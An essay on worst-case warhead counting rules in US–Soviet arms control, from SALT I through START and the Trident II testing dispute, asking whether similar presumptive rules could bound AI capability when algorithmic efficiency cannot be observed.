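# Worst-case counting rules in nuclear arms control and whether they could bound AI capability

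## What could not be seen: warheads inside missiles and efficiency inside AI training

A worst-case counting rule is an arms control provision that assigns an agreed number to something neither side can check, set at or near the most the other side could plausibly have. American and Soviet negotiators wrote the best-known rules of this kind for nuclear warheads. Satellite photographs showed how many missile silos a country had, but not how many warheads were on the missile in each silo. From the late 1970s, the two governments therefore agreed to count each missile's warheads based on flight tests of its type or a negotiated figure, regardless of how many it actually carried.

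People who want international limits on artificial intelligence face a similar problem. They may be able to establish how much computing a rival used to train a model, but they are much less likely to find out how efficiently the rival used it. Whether worst-case counting rules would also work for AI depends on the details of both cases.

### How one missile delivers several warheads

A ballistic missile fires its engines only at the start of its flight and then coasts, so the payload's speed and direction when the engines stop determine where it lands. A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) adds a step between the engine burn and the coasting phase.

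The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing LGM-30G Minuteman III* describes the flight of the American missile that introduced MIRVs in 1970. Three solid-fuel booster stages fire one after another, and each drops away as it burns out. About three minutes after launch, small rockets slow the third stage and the front section flies on without it. This section, the post-boost vehicle or "bus", is a small stage with its own liquid-fuel motor. The bus steers to a chosen point and releases one re-entry vehicle (RV), the casing that carries a single warhead back through the atmosphere. It then changes its speed and heading slightly and releases the next. An RV has no engine to correct its path, so a small difference at release grows into a large one over thousands of miles, and two RVs from the same bus can fall on different targets.

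The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)* traces the bus to Able-Star and Transtage, two American space vehicles that could put several satellites into different orbits. MIRVs also required warheads small enough for one missile to carry several. The same account puts the yield of a Minuteman III warhead at roughly 170 kilotons, compared with 1.2 megatons for the Minuteman I.

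None of this shows on the outside. The Peacekeeper, a later and more powerful American missile, carried ten RVs on its bus. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Peacekeeper Re-entry Vehicles & Deployment Bus*, an aerodynamic shroud covered them at launch and came off only in space. An overhead photograph would have shown the same cone whether it covered one warhead or ten.

### What a rival could watch

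The two governments monitored each other by "national technical means", which are the satellites, radars and signals interception a state uses on its own to check a treaty without entering the other side's territory. These worked well for silos. A silo is a large hole in the ground that takes a long time to build and never moves, so a satellite can photograph it repeatedly.

Herbert Scoville, a former science official at the CIA, told a Senate subcommittee that a crew could replace one large warhead with several smaller ones without changing the missile's external shape (quoted in Potter, 1977, *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*). To detect the change, an inspector at the silo would have to look inside the re-entry vehicle, or use something like X-rays at close range, and would have to arrive on short notice, before anyone could swap the payload. Scoville thought the Soviet Union would almost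 certainly refuse such visits and doubted that the United States could accept them either. Lowenthal (1982), a specialist at the US Congress's research service, also saw physical inspection as the only sure way to count the warheads on a missile once it was in its launcher, and added in *The START Proposal* that anything short of comprehensive, repeated inspection would leave doubts.

Flight tests revealed more, because an owner who wants to rely on a MIRVed missile has to fire it, and the RVs then leave the bus in space and come down separately, within reach of foreign sensors. Harold Brown, the US defense secretary, told the Senate in 1979 that a weapon needed between 20 and 30 tests before it could be considered reliable, and that the United States could monitor enough of them to build a record of what the missile did. Potter, relying on work by Ted Greenwood, a scholar of the MIRV programme,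 lists land-based radars, satellites and shipboard sensors as the main instruments, with the most useful observations coming from ships and aircraft near the point of impact. This monitoring was good but imperfect. Greenwood warned that a bus built to spread its RVs widely could perhaps release them close together in a test, making the missile look like a cruder system whose warheads all fall around one target.

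Each side could thus learn how many warheads a type of missile could release, but not how many a particular deployed missile carried.

### SALT I and the trouble with counting launchers

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty on missile defences and an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, which is what people usually mean by SALT I. The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reproduces a State Department account, describes intensive research beforehand into how to verify an agreement without access to the other side's territory. Both governments promised not to interfere with national technical means of verification or deliberately hide things from them. The two sides checked compliance by satellite, without on-site inspections, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's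 *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) notes.

The agreement limited launchers, meaning the silos and submarine tubes from which missiles are fired. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* reports that the United States could keep 1,054 silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and 710 tubes for submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), while the Soviet Union could keep 1,618 silos and 950 tubes. Lowenthal thinks the agreement limited launchers, rather than missiles or warheads, partly because of what monitoring could and could not do. It did not restrict warheads, so both governments could still put MIRVs on the missiles in their permitted silos.

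Lowenthal's figures for 1982 include 550 Minuteman III missiles, reportedly with three warheads each, which makes 550 launchers but 1,650 warheads. Returning to single warheads would have cut the warhead count to 550 without changing the launcher count.

In 1972 the omission even helped the two sides reach an agreement. *SALT II*, a history from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, explains the higher Soviet launcher ceilings as compensation for American leads in warheads, MIRV technology and accuracy. The agreement fixed the ceilings, but the American leads could shrink. Soviet engineers were already working on MIRVs, and their missiles had far greater throw-weight, the weight of RVs, dispensing mechanism and decoys that a missile can deliver. Once the Soviet Union put MIRVs on those missiles, it would have more warheads as well as more launchers.

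Officials worried about more than the total number of warheads. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for each enemy silo it destroys. With several accurate warheads on each missile, one missile can threaten several silos, and the side that shoots first may come out ahead. The Pentagon history describes a fear that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could wipe out America's land-based force in a surprise attack. Many in Washington disagreed. The Air Force thought the danger was grossly exaggerated, the Joint Chiefs considered such a strike extremely unlikely, and Potter argued in 1977 that the missiles on submarines would survive to retaliate. Whoever was right, counting silos was a flawed measure, because two forces with the same number of silos could differ several times over in warheads and still count as equal under SALT I.

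### The treaties from 1972 to 2026

Later agreements shifted from counting launchers towards counting warheads. The signature dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). "Attributed warheads" are the warheads a treaty counts for a missile, regardless of how many it actually carries.

| Agreement | Signed | What it counted, for missiles | Status |
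|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | Launchers | Ran from 1972 to 1977 |
| SALT II | 1979 | Launchers, with a separate limit on launchers of MIRVed missiles | Never ratified |
| START I | 1991 | Missiles and their attributed warheads | In force from 1994 to 2009 |
| New START | 2010 | Missiles and the warheads actually on them | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

SALT II introduced the presumption that every missile of a type was MIRVed once its owner had tested one with MIRVs. In June 1982 Lowenthal still described the treaty as pending, and it was never ratified.

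For missiles, New START replaced presumed warhead numbers with a count of actual warheads, which was possible because the parties let inspectors in. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, though his officials said Russia would keep to the limits. When the treaty lapsed three years later, the two largest arsenals had no binding caps for the first time in more than half a century. Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports no timetable for the dialogue and no plan for arms control talks. None of these treaties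 is now in force, so anyone borrowing from them today can draw only on their past record.

### Training compute, and what leaves no trace

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, through multiplication and addition, until the model does well on its training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A large training run uses 10^25 FLOP or more.

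The total comes from three quantities that anyone can multiply together:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Somebody has to buy those chips, house them, and power and cool them for a month.

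This physical bulk is the main reason proposals for checking AI agreements so often begin with compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, argues that large clusters of chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and that an inspector can measure them in definite units such as operations per second. It also identifies a bottleneck in the chip supply, because one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

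Still, a data centre seems only partly observable, and it is harder to limit by treaty than a silo. A developer can rent capacity in another country, and smugglers can move chips. A data centre can also switch between training models and answering customers' questions, whereas a silo has one use, so a count of chips gives only an upper limit on training compute. Devices on the chips might close some of these gaps. The brief reports that experts disagree sharply about whether such devices could work between rival states, with optimists estimating two years and tens of millions of dollars and pessimists saying the devices will never work.

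Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, is harder to observe. Developers improve it through better methods and data. A team might redesign its model to learn more from each example, or remove the half of its training text that did not help. The next run can then produce a much better model using the same chips for the same length of time and a similar amount of electricity. The improvement consists of code, data and know-how. The UN board notes that these are easy to copy and share, and counts this as a reason to monitor compute instead.

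The brief describes tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the connections between chips, both of which engineers could fit to existing hardware. These could show an outsider how much energy the chips used and how much they communicated, but nothing about the computation inside them. An outsider might learn more by testing the finished model, but only if the developer releases it or grants access.

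Effective compute joins the visible quantity to the hidden one:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency here is relative to a stated reference date. A developer using the methods of that date has an efficiency of 1, and one with an efficiency of 10 needs a tenth as much compute to reach the same capability.

If two developers each truthfully declare a run of 10^25 FLOP, but the first has an efficiency of 1 and the second an efficiency of 10, their effective compute is 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP respectively. To match the second developer without improving its efficiency, the first would have to run its 10,000 chips for about 290 days instead of 29, or use 100,000 chips. An inspector would have a good chance of noticing either change, but would see no sign of the second developer's greater efficiency. Both developers would comply with a limit of 10^25 declared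 FLOP.

Negotiators in 1972 had a similar gap in their accounts, because they could count missiles but did not count the warheads that multiplied each missile's force. Training efficiency is harder to measure than warheads, which someone with enough access can count. Efficiency is a ratio that depends on the reference date and the chosen test of capability, and it keeps growing, at a rate on which published estimates disagree. Measuring it between rivals therefore looks unpromising, as counting warheads did when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to presume a number of warheads for every missile of a type. Could rivals similarly agree on a presumed efficiency for every declared FLOP?

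## SALT II: one test with multiple warheads counted for the whole type

American and Soviet leaders agreed to limit MIRVs before they had agreed how to count them. At Vladivostok in November 1974, Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev settled on a ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed systems for each side, according to the official narrative of the SALT II negotiations. Satellites could not show which silos and submarine tubes held missiles with MIRVs, so the negotiators decided that if a type of missile had ever been flight-tested with MIRVs, every missile of that type would count as carrying them. Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979.

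### How one flight test counted against every launcher

Article II(5) of the SALT II treaty (1979) defines a launcher of MIRVed missiles as one of a type that its owner has developed and tested for launching them. The agreed statements and common understandings beneath the article spell out how this works:

1. If a government flight-tests a missile with two or more independently targetable RVs, every missile of that type counts as MIRVed, even if the government has also tested the type with a single RV.
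2. Any launcher that contains or launches a MIRVed missile counts as a launcher of MIRVed missiles.
3. All other launchers of the same type then count as well, except those used only for tests and training.

RVs are "independently targetable" if the bus, or devices on the RVs, can steer them to separate aim points along unrelated trajectories. The definition also covers any future device that could do this. A cruder missile whose RVs all fall around one target is not covered, so the rule depended on observers being able to tell the two types apart in a test. Greenwood feared that a bus could make this difficult by releasing its RVs close together.

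Lowenthal gives the rule's popular form, "Once MIRVed, all MIRVed". The rule mattered most for three Soviet ICBMs, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, because the Soviet Union had tested each both with MIRVs and with a single RV. His figures for 1982 include 58 SS-18s with one RV each. Under the type rule, each of their silos counted as much against the Soviet allowance as a silo holding an SS-18 with ten RVs.

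Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, regarded this rule as a big concession. In the Soviet *Record of Conversation between Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko and President Carter* (1977), he reminded Carter that a missile tested "even once" with MIRVs would bring every missile of its type into the count. Carter replied that the concession was not one-sided, because otherwise somebody would have to check every missile.

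A launcher stayed in the count until its owner dismantled it, destroyed it, or removed it by another agreed procedure. A silo under conversion entered the count once the work made its purpose clear, and a converted submarine's tubes entered when the submarine first went to sea. The two governments also promised that, among launchers built or substantially altered after the treaty took effect, those for MIRVed missiles would look different from the outside. Either government could still have single-warhead missiles that did not count as MIRVed, but only if it used a missile type that had never flown with MIRVs, in a type of launcher that had never held a missile type flown with them.

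Article V set three nested ceilings, all within an overall limit on strategic launchers and bombers that was to fall from 2,400 to 2,250 in 1981.

| Ceiling | What it covered |
|---|---|
| 1,320 | Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs and SLBMs, MIRVed ballistic missiles carried by aircraft, and heavy bombers with cruise missiles of more than 600 km range |
| 1,200 | The same, without the bombers |
| 820 | Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs only |

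The United States proposed the 1,200 figure. Gromyko offered 1,250 at a second meeting a few days after the first, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Carter held out for the lower number because it left room for 120 bombers with cruise missiles under the 1,320 ceiling. He saw those bombers as a balance to the 308 heavy missiles that the Soviet Union could keep and the United States was not allowed to build.

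### The silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The type rule was hardest to apply to two Soviet missile fields in Ukraine. Fred Iklé described the problem to Henry Kissinger in 1976 in a secret *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*. The fields together had 180 launchers, all of the type that American analysts associated with the SS-19. Intelligence indicated that some held SS-19s and others held SS-11s, an older missile without MIRVs, but there was no hard evidence of how many held each.

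The Soviet delegation in Geneva had just indicated that it would count all launchers of SS-17s, SS-18s and SS-19s, but treat these two fields as a special case. It said most of the launchers there held missiles without MIRVs. On a strict reading of the type rule, all 180 still counted, so the Soviet Union would be counted as having MIRVed missiles it did not have. If the United States accepted an exception, it would have to work out what was in each silo and keep checking in case crews replaced an SS-11 with an SS-19.

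In September 1977, Carter asked for all the launchers in both fields to count towards the 820. Gromyko later agreed, though he called the issue "artificially contrived" and maintained that American satellites could tell the two kinds of launcher apart by their visible features. The State Department's note-taker recorded that he repeated and stressed the word "all" and described the decision as painful. He also said his government had made the decision in view of Carter's statement that there would be no separate limit on putting MIRVs on heavy missiles.

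One sentence in the treaty counts all ICBM launchers in the two areas toward the Article V totals, whatever they contain. The 180 launchers took up 22 percent of the Soviet ceiling of 820. If the Soviet delegation's description in 1976 was accurate, more than 90 of them held missiles without MIRVs at the time. The overcount was probably temporary, because the silos counted either way, which gave the Soviet Union good reason to replace the remaining SS-11s with SS-19s.

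### A cap on the RVs in each missile

A missile counted once under the three ceilings whether it carried two RVs or fourteen. The negotiators limited the number of RVs per missile separately, in Article IV(10) to (13), based on what each side had tested by 1 May 1979.

Paragraph 10, the strictest of the four, covered the ICBMs that existed on that date. Neither side could test or deploy an ICBM type with more RVs than that type had already carried in a flight test. Paragraph 11 limited the one new type of light ICBM that each side could develop to ten RVs, the most that any ICBM had carried. The limit would then drop to the number the new type had flown with by its 25th launch, or by its last launch before deployment if that came sooner. Paragraph 12 capped every SLBM at fourteen RVs, and paragraph 13 capped ballistic missiles launched from aircraft at ten.

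The two governments wrote into the treaty the largest number of warheads tested on each missile type, so neither could later dispute the figures. The table below adds the cap that follows from paragraphs 10 and 12, along with the American names for the Soviet missiles, which come from the National Academies' reprint of the treaty.

| Missile | Owner | Based in | Most RVs in a flight test | Cap on RVs |
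|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | United States | Silos | 7 | 7 |
| Poseidon C-3 | United States | Submarines | 14 | 14 |
| Trident C-4 | United States | Submarines | 7 | 14 |
| RS-16 (SS-17) | Soviet Union | Silos | 4 | 4 |
| RS-18 (SS-19) | Soviet Union | Silos | 6 | 6 |
| RS-20 (SS-18) | Soviet Union | Silos | 10 | 10 |
| RSM-50 (SS-N-18) | Soviet Union | Submarines | 7 | 14 |

The freeze was therefore tighter on land than at sea. The Trident C-4 and the RSM-50 had each flown with seven RVs, but the treaty allowed twice as many. The United States separately promised to keep Minuteman III at the three RVs it had deployed, although it had tested the missile with seven. The treaty also set minimum weights for the RVs on ICBMs.

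### Why a manoeuvre counted even when no RV came off

Counting the RVs that came down in a test could miss part of what the test had achieved, because a bus can make the manoeuvres that precede a release without releasing anything. If a missile carries ten RVs but its bus makes fourteen targeting manoeuvres, the crew has rehearsed an attack on fourteen targets, while radar near the point of impact detects only ten RVs.

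One of the agreed statements closed this gap for flights after 1 May 1979. Under it, a test could include no more "procedures for releasing or for dispensing" than the number of RVs the missile was allowed to carry. These were defined as the manoeuvres for aiming and releasing an RV, whether or not the bus released one. Releases of decoys and other aids for getting past missile defences did not count, provided the bus carried them out differently from the release of an RV. Otherwise a government could have passed off extra RV manoeuvres as decoy drops.

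Reports about the SS-18 suggest that the problem was real. The treaty lists the missile at ten RVs, but Lowenthal notes that the Soviet Union had reportedly tested it in a way that would allow it to dispense fourteen. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* gives the same two numbers. The newsletter Soviet Aerospace's *Former CIA Analyst Warns of Soviet SALT II Deception* (1979) reports higher figures from David Sullivan, a former CIA analyst who had gone to work for a Republican senator. Sullivan claimed that the SS-18 had shown it could dispense 12 to 14 payloads in late 1978 and 20 on 26 April. He said he was relying on a highly classified CIA study, so his audience could not check the figure of 20.

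If his date is right, the last of these flights took place five days before the limit on manoeuvres began to apply. The limit would stop Soviet crews from practising the longer sequence again, but they would keep what they had already learned.

### No ceiling on total warheads

SALT II used the maximum number of RVs tested on a type of missile to decide which launchers counted as MIRVed and how many RVs an ICBM could carry, but it did not limit the total number of warheads. A government could fill its 820 places for MIRVed ICBMs with four-RV missiles, giving it 3,280 warheads on them, or with ten-RV missiles, giving it 8,200, and comply with the treaty either way.

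Opponents of the treaty noticed this. Brown had claimed that SALT II limited the number of warheads the Soviet Union could aim at American forces. In *Brown's Deceit on Warhead Limits*, the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly describes two long conversations in which she asked a Pentagon spokesman, James Freeman, to show her where the treaty did this. Freeman could not cite a provision, but argued that the limit followed from the combined effect of the rules on different launchers.

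Freeman had a point, since a cap on launchers and a cap on RVs per missile together imply a maximum number of RVs. For MIRVed ICBMs the maximum was 8,200, assuming a government could build its new light missile with ten RVs and put one in every permitted launcher. That was far too high to restrain either side soon. Lowenthal estimated that each side had about 7,500 warheads in 1982, including those on submarine missiles.

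Edward Rowny, a general who had represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks, objected to the numbers the treaty accepted. In an oral history, *Edward L. Rowny*, he points out that the smallest Soviet system had four warheads and the SS-18 had ten, and he puts the Soviet advantage in warheads at three to one. He had once thought the advantage unimportant because American missiles were more accurate, but he turned against the treaty when Soviet accuracy caught up.

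Rowny was right that SALT II left the Soviet advantage on land in place, but the treaty did stop that advantage from growing in one respect. If the SS-18 could release fourteen warheads, as the reports suggested, limiting 308 of these missiles to ten each kept up to 1,232 warheads off them.

### Why flight tests were usable evidence

Flight tests suited this purpose because the missile's owner had to conduct them and the other side could observe them. Lowenthal explains that the United States could observe the release of MIRVs directly, or by radar and other surveillance, even when a Soviet test flight stayed within Soviet territory.

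A missile's owner needed more than one or two tests. Brown told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee at its hearings on the treaty in July 1979 that he estimated 20 to 30. With that many, American monitors could miss several flights and still learn what the missile carried. If the Soviet Union wanted more RVs on a missile than it had ever tested, it could run a new series of tests, which the United States would have a good chance of noticing, or rely on a payload that had never flown.

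The treaty used a similar number in its rules for the new light ICBM, whose design could still change during the first 25 launches, or until the last launch before deployment if that came first. During the last twelve of those launches, its length, diameter, launch-weight and throw-weight could not vary by more than 10 percent from one flight to another, so the other side would have a run of consistent tests from which to establish the missile's characteristics. After that, each measurement had to stay within 5 percent of the established value.

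The two governments also exchanged figures for the launchers in each category and agreed to update them regularly. According to the official narrative, the United States did not require the Soviet figures for verification or rely on them. It used its own observations, and the exchange helped ensure that both sides applied the rules the same way.

### Doubts about the rule

Sullivan thought that the Soviet Union could get round the cap of ten by spreading its tests over several flights. Each flight would stay within the cap but try a different combination of payloads, and together the flights would prepare the SS-18 to carry more. The limit on manoeuvres did not rule this out, because it applied to one flight at a time. But no single flight would have tested the complete payload. If Brown was right about how much testing a reliable weapon needed, this would have been a risky way to gain a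 few extra warheads per missile. It might have appealed more to a government that wanted the option of adding them in a crisis.

Carter had pointed out another gap to Gromyko in 1977: a country could test a new missile without MIRVs and install an existing set on it afterwards. The type rule would not count such a missile as MIRVed, because its owner had never tested it with MIRVs. Gromyko first thought Carter meant that the United States could not recognise MIRVs in a test, and asked since when the United States was "a technically underdeveloped country". Carter wanted to stop testing of all new ICBMs except a few that the two sides might name.

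The final treaty came close to that. It banned new types of ICBM, except for one light type on each side. A missile counted as new if it differed from existing types in its number of stages or type of propellant, or by more than 5 percent in size, launch-weight or throw-weight. On land, this narrowed Carter's gap to one new missile type per side.

Senators also worried that the United States would not see enough of the tests. The treaty required advance notice of ICBM launches, except single launches from test ranges or deployment areas that stayed within the launching country's territory. *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*, a press report from the time, says that John Glenn, a Democrat whom colleagues treated as the key senator on verification, was considering a reservation that would require notice of every missile test. The United States had also lost its monitoring sites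 in Iran because of the revolution there. Brown estimated that it would take about a year to recover enough monitoring capability to verify SALT II adequately.

In May 1979, Kaiser reported in *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals* that the Soviet Union had again encoded the radio signals from an SS-18 test. The treaty restricted this practice where it impeded verification. The encoding probably interfered less with counting RVs than with other measurements. Radar can follow RVs as they separate without the missile's signals, whereas Lowenthal notes that estimates of throw-weight depended largely on those signals.

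He also raises a difficulty that better equipment would not solve. The missiles already in Soviet silos had completed their main test series, and the Soviet Union would now fire them only occasionally to check that they still worked, so American monitors would have fewer chances to observe them. This was only a minor problem for the type rule, because one past test with MIRVs permanently classified a missile type. The cap on RVs depended more on new information, since the Soviet Union could in principle change the payload of an old missile at any time.

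The Senate never voted on the treaty. On 3 January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked it to delay consideration. Each government said it would observe the terms as long as the other did, and Ronald Reagan continued the policy after he took office. In 1984 and 1985 he accused the Soviet Union of violating its commitment, and in May 1986 he announced that the SALT limits would no longer guide decisions about American forces.

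By then, negotiators had already turned to the table of tested maxima for START, Reagan's new talks. START was meant to limit warheads themselves, so negotiators needed a warhead number for every missile. Secretary of State Alexander Haig told the Senate in May 1982 that the United States would use some of the data from the earlier agreements.

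## Minuteman III, Poseidon and Trident II: what a strict rule would have cost

On 9 May 1982, two days before Haig's testimony, Reagan proposed that each side keep at most 850 ICBMs and SLBMs, carrying at most 5,000 warheads. Only 2,500 of those warheads would have been allowed on ICBMs.

The obvious way to count warheads from the SALT II table was a maximum-tested rule, which credits every missile of a type with the largest number of RVs that the type has carried in a flight test. Under SALT II, a country lost nothing by deploying a missile with fewer RVs than its cap. Under a ceiling on total warheads, it would lose room for real warheads, because the rule would also count warheads that the missile didn't carry.

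### Lowenthal's count

In June 1982 Lowenthal worked out how far a maximum-tested rule would overstate the forces of the time. These are his main results:

| Missile | Number of missiles | RVs on each | RVs credited to each | Warheads carried | Warheads counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 550 | 3 | 7 | 1,650 | 3,850 |
| Poseidon | 320 | 9 or 10 on average | 14 | 2,880 to 3,200 | 4,480 |
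| SS-18 | 308 | 1, 8 or 10 | 14 | 2,108 | 4,312 |

The Soviet row is the least certain. Of the 308 SS-18s, 58 carried one warhead, 225 carried eight and 25 carried ten. Lowenthal credited all of them with the reported fourteen rather than the ten in the agreed SALT II table. Even at ten each, the SS-18s would count as 3,080 warheads, 972 more than they carried. The Minuteman III figure was harder to dispute because it came from that table.

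The Minuteman IIIs carried well under the 2,500 warheads that Reagan's ICBM ceiling allowed, but the counting rule would have put them well over it. Counted at seven warheads each, only 357 missiles would have fit under the ceiling (2,500 ÷ 7), compared with 833 at the three each actually carried (2,500 ÷ 3). The United States would have had to give up 193 Minuteman IIIs, and the remaining 357 would have carried 1,071 warheads, less than half of what the treaty allowed. The Soviet Union could have kept 178 SS-18s at fourteen warheads each, or 250 at ten, with almost no room left for SS-17s or SS-19s.

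### Fuller missiles and fewer silos

Lowenthal saw that the rule would encourage both sides to fill their missiles. A Minuteman III would count as seven warheads whether it carried three or seven, so its owner could add the last four without counting more against the ceiling. If the United States filled all 357 missiles, they would carry 2,499 warheads, up from the 1,650 previously carried by 550 missiles. A treaty meant to reduce warheads could have left the Minuteman force with more of them. A government might not fill every missile, because warheads cost money and a heavier payload shortens a missile's range, but it would have less reason to hold back than under a rule that counted each added warhead.

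Lowenthal also warned that the rule would leave so few launchers that a first strike might look more attractive. With 2,500 warheads on ICBMs, the Soviet Union could aim seven at each of 357 silos, but only three at each of 833. Submarines would not fully compensate for the lost silos, because the rule would reduce their missiles too. If the United States had split the 5,000 warheads evenly between Minuteman III and Poseidon, it could have kept 357 Minuteman IIIs and 178 Poseidons, a total of 535 missiles, compared with the 850 allowed under Reagan's plan. A navy also has less freedom to adjust its numbers, because a submarine's missiles go to sea together. Lowenthal's example is an Ohio-class submarine, whose 24 Trident I missiles with eight RVs each would use up 192 of the allowed warheads at once.

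Counting Minuteman III at three warheads would have avoided much of this, and in SALT II the United States had promised to keep it at three. Lowenthal thought neither side could easily accept such a promise once forces shrank. When each side had thousands of warheads, some analysts believed any cheating small enough to escape notice would be too small to matter. With smaller forces, fewer hidden warheads would be enough to upset the balance. Deep cuts therefore made a strict count more necessary but more burdensome. The alternative was inspection, which Lowenthal doubted the two governments would accept.

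A missile's owner did have some control over the count, because it chose how many RVs to test it with. The M-X, which became the Peacekeeper, could carry twelve RVs, but Lowenthal expected the United States to test it with ten, in which case it would count as ten. Five years later the Pentagon faced a similar choice with a new submarine missile and decided to test it with the larger number.

### The plan to fly Trident II with twelve warheads

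By 1987 the START negotiators were working on a ceiling of 6,000 strategic warheads for each side, and the United States wanted no more than 4,800 of them on ballistic missiles. The Navy was then testing the Trident II (D-5), which was to replace the Trident I. Jeffrey Merkley analysed the tests for Congress that November in the Congressional Budget Office's *The Trident II Missile Test Program* (1987).

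The Navy was designing the missile in two versions. One carried eight large RVs, each with a reported yield of 400 to 500 kilotons, for use against heavily protected targets such as the newer Soviet silos. The other carried twelve smaller RVs of about 100 kilotons, which engineers made room for by fitting an adapter ring to the bus. The Navy could take these smaller RVs from its Trident I missiles and aim them at the far larger number of less protected targets. It planned to deploy the eight-warhead version from 1989 and the twelve-warhead version from about 1993.

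Seven of the 30 planned development flights had taken place by November. Only the sixth, in September, used the twelve-warhead version. It carried nine RVs and an electronics package. The eighth was to fill all twelve places, with eleven RVs and a guidance package, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Tests Could Complicate Arms Talks*.

The State Department and, reportedly, the Navy had opposed testing the missile with more than eight warheads, but Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, won the argument at the White House in August. Les Aspin, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, accused him of wanting to "throw sand in the works" of the arms talks, which Weinberger denied. Other critics objected mainly to the timing, because the twelve-warhead version was still years from deployment and the Soviet delegation was asking to count every new missile at the largest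 number of warheads it had carried in a test. The United States had neither accepted nor rejected this proposal.

In November, the Los Angeles Times editorial *Call It Off* argued that after one flight with twelve warheads, the Soviet Union could justifiably count every Trident II as carrying twelve. The United States might then decide to put twelve on all of them. On 20 submarines with 24 missiles each, four extra warheads per missile would add 1,920 warheads at a time when the two governments were trying to halve their arsenals.

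### Fewer submarines and phantom warheads

Under a warhead limit, counting more warheads per missile would have left the Navy with fewer submarines. A Trident submarine with 24 missiles counts as 192 warheads if each missile counts as eight, and as 288 if each counts as twelve. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that if the United States set aside 3,500 warheads for submarines, it could have 18 Tridents at the lower count but only 12 at the higher. The country then had 36 missile submarines, most of them older. The Navy would have to divide the 12 between two oceans. With one to three in port on each coast at any time, six to ten would be at sea. Each would be a more valuable target, so the Soviet Union might put more effort into trailing or sabotaging them.

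Even at eight warheads per missile, the warhead limit could be tight. In the Naval Submarine League's *TRIDENT WARHEADS*, a letter replying to an October 1989 article, the writer expected ICBMs to take up 2,250 of the 4,900 missile warheads then under discussion. The remaining 2,650 would be enough for 13 submarines, but the article had called 18 "a minimum". At twelve warheads per missile, they would be enough for nine.

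The strict rule would also have counted warheads that did not exist. Every Trident II with eight large RVs would have counted as twelve warheads, adding four "phantom" warheads to the American total. The Congressional Budget Office looked at two possible forces under a ceiling of 4,800 warheads. One had about half its warheads on submarines, with half the submarine missiles carrying eight warheads each, which produced 432 phantoms. The other had about 80 percent on submarines, with three quarters of the submarine missiles carrying eight, which produced 936.

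To measure the effect of the phantom warheads, the study compared each force with an identical one in which real warheads replaced them. Against 5,000 very well protected targets, the phantom warheads reduced the share destroyed by at most 4 percentage points for the first force and 12 for the second. After a Soviet attack, the difference was at most 10 points. The study concluded that this would probably have little effect on deterrence, and that politics might matter more. A treaty with equal ceilings would in practice have allowed the Soviet Union more missile warheads than the United States, which could have been hard to defend in Washington.

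The United States could have eliminated the phantom warheads by deploying only the twelve-warhead version of the Trident II, in line with Lowenthal's warning about the incentive to fill every missile. But that would have meant giving up the large RVs, only eight of which fit on a Trident II, and with them the ability to destroy the hardest targets from submarines, which the administration had made a major goal.

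### Weinberger's objection

Weinberger defended the tests in a phone interview with the Los Angeles Times. He wanted to test the missile at its designed capacity to make sure it worked, as he would with any weapon. He did not think a counting rule from a treaty no longer in effect should prevent that, and he called the rule "silly . . . and also contrary to fact". Many missiles carry fewer warheads than they did in tests, he said, because a lighter load gives them longer range and often better accuracy. He wanted future agreements to count the warheads actually on each missile.

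Weinberger was right on the facts, as the gap between three and seven warheads on Minuteman III shows. But negotiators had never meant the rule to describe real payloads, and his alternative required someone to look inside the missiles. That had seemed close to impossible in 1982 but was becoming more realistic by late 1987, when American negotiators were offering to let Soviet inspectors check missiles from American submarines.

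Inspection would still not have answered the main Soviet concern.

### Why Moscow would resist counting eight

The Congressional Budget Office expected strong Soviet resistance if the United States finished testing the twelve-warhead version and then asked for a count of eight. An inspector could confirm that a missile had eight warheads on the day of the visit, but the United States could later withdraw from the treaty and quickly add four more to each missile, with good reason to expect the larger payload to work. This move, called "break-out" in arms control, would add up to 1,728 warheads across 18 submarines, more than a third of the proposed 4,800.

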